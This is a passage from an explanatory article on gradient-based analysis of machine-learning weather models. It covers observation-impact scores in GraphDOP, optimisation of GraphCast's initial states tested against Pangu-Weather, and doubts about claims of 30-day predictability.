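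These maps look sensible, but the researchers had no physics-based map to compare them with. They concede that some of their interpretation is speculative.

They also estimated how much each observation changed the forecast error. Let b be GraphDOP's earlier forecast of a measurement, a the actual measurement and e the error of the new forecast. The impact of the measurement is

(a − b) · ½ · (slope of e at the earlier forecasts + slope of e at the actual measurements)

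If a thermometer reads 2 degrees above the earlier forecast and the two slopes are −0.3 and −0.1, their average is −0.2 and the impact is 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, so the reading reduced the error. This impact is an attribution with the earlier forecast as the baseline. The method is like integrated gradients, but uses the slope only at the two ends of the path.

In the first two months of 2023, most types of observation reduced the forecast error 12 hours ahead, but two microwave channels increased it. Both channels respond to a mixture of the surface and the air above it, which may be hard for GraphDOP to separate. The obvious test is to remove both channels and see whether the forecasts improve, but Laloyaux and colleagues leave that for later work.

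An accurate observation can get a harmful score, because the score reflects the model's faults as well as the observation's quality. GraphDOP's forecasts for northern Canada were a few tenths of a degree too cold. Thermometer readings colder than the earlier forecast reinforced that bias and tended to increase the error, even if they were accurate, while warmer readings tended to reduce it.

### Correcting the initial state

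The same ambiguity is much more serious when researchers use gradients to change the initial conditions. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for starting states from which GraphCast would have forecast the following weeks more accurately. They began with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which also served as the record of what happened next. The method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the inputs change:

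```
x = ERA5 state at the start and six hours earlier
for window = 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 days:
    repeat 100 times (50 for windows of 10 days or more):
        run GraphCast from x to the end of the window
        L = average squared error against ERA5
        g = derivative of L with respect to x
        x = Adam update of x using g
return x
```

Starting with a short window makes the search easier, because the gradients become more complicated as the forecast gets longer. Repeated updates also let the method follow a curved response, which a single gradient can't do.

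They applied it to 732 start times in 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by at least 77% in every case and by 86% on average, which corresponds to a reduction of about 63% in typical error. With higher numerical precision and windows of up to 32 days, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days, although meteorologists have long put the limit for such forecasts at about two weeks.

These experiments show that GraphCast's gradients describe GraphCast well. Each correction is in effect a long series of perturb-and-rerun checks, and the forecast kept improving as the gradients predicted. None of these were real forecasts, because the method requires data on the later weather.

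Some evidence suggests that the corrections also repaired errors in ERA5. The corrections were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

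Vonich and Hakim then gave the corrected states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network. At day four, the corrections reduced GraphCast's squared error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Part of the gap may be technical, since Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two starting times and a finer grid. In their earlier study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, both networks had improved by similar amounts, which suggested that model error wasn't important, but the larger sample overturned that conclusion.

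### Repairing the state or compensating for the model

Adjusting the initial state to perfect a model's forecast can make that state less accurate. Suppose today's value is 10 and tomorrow's will be 0.9 times that, or 9. A model with a coefficient of 0.8 forecasts 8. Following the model's gradient, an analyst would raise today's value to 11.25 to get a forecast of exactly 9, even though the original 10 was right. A second model with the correct coefficient would reveal the mistake, because it would forecast about 10.1 from 11.25 instead of 9.

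In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) investigated how much of this had happened. For 36 dates in 2017, they compared correcting the initial state with correcting GraphCast itself. They corrected the model using *low-rank adaptation*, which adds a small trainable adjustment to the existing weights, and fitted a separate adjustment for each date.

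Correcting only the initial state reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 79%, correcting only the weights reduced it by 76%, and correcting both reduced it by 80%. Because these reductions are so similar, an analyst can infer almost nothing from them about whether the original error came from the initial state or the model.

To separate the two, they also tested changes to the initial state in Pangu-Weather. They kept a change only if it improved both networks' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the average reduction in error for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, over ten days.

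| Forecast | Without referee | With referee |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, corrected state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, corrected state only | 14% | 21% |
| GraphCast, corrected state and weights | Not applicable | 75% |

With the referee, the corrected state helped GraphCast far less and Pangu-Weather somewhat more, so much of the original correction probably compensated for GraphCast's own errors. But we can't simply split the 79% into 31% repair and 48% compensation, because the two kinds of correction interact. The adjusted weights did little without the matching initial state, and made the day-five forecast 9% worse.

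Pangu-Weather's improvement from 14% to 21% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure selected changes that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts for those same ten days, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Both networks learned from ERA5 and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that agreement between the two doesn't prove the corrected state is more accurate, and call for tests against independent observations and other models.

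The results also weaken the claim about 30-day predictability. The two-week limit rests on the "butterfly effect", the rapid growth of tiny errors at small scales. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny disturbances didn't grow as fast early on as expected, and in others the growth came only from numerical noise. A network without this effect may be easier than the real atmosphere to steer towards a known outcome weeks ahead.

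In June 2026, Vonich and Hakim argued that the missing effect might not matter, because their corrected forecasts matched real weather and not just another GraphCast run. They also doubted that the corrections were *adversarial* changes, which are small changes to the input that exploit a network's quirks. One reason they gave was that such attacks try to increase the error. But some attacks steer a network towards a chosen output by reducing the error relative to that output.

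The corrections may also overfit, since each one can adjust 10.8 million numbers to match one known sequence of weather. By November, Vonich and Hakim were less sure that their 30-day result showed a longer limit to atmospheric predictability, and wrote that they could not tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.
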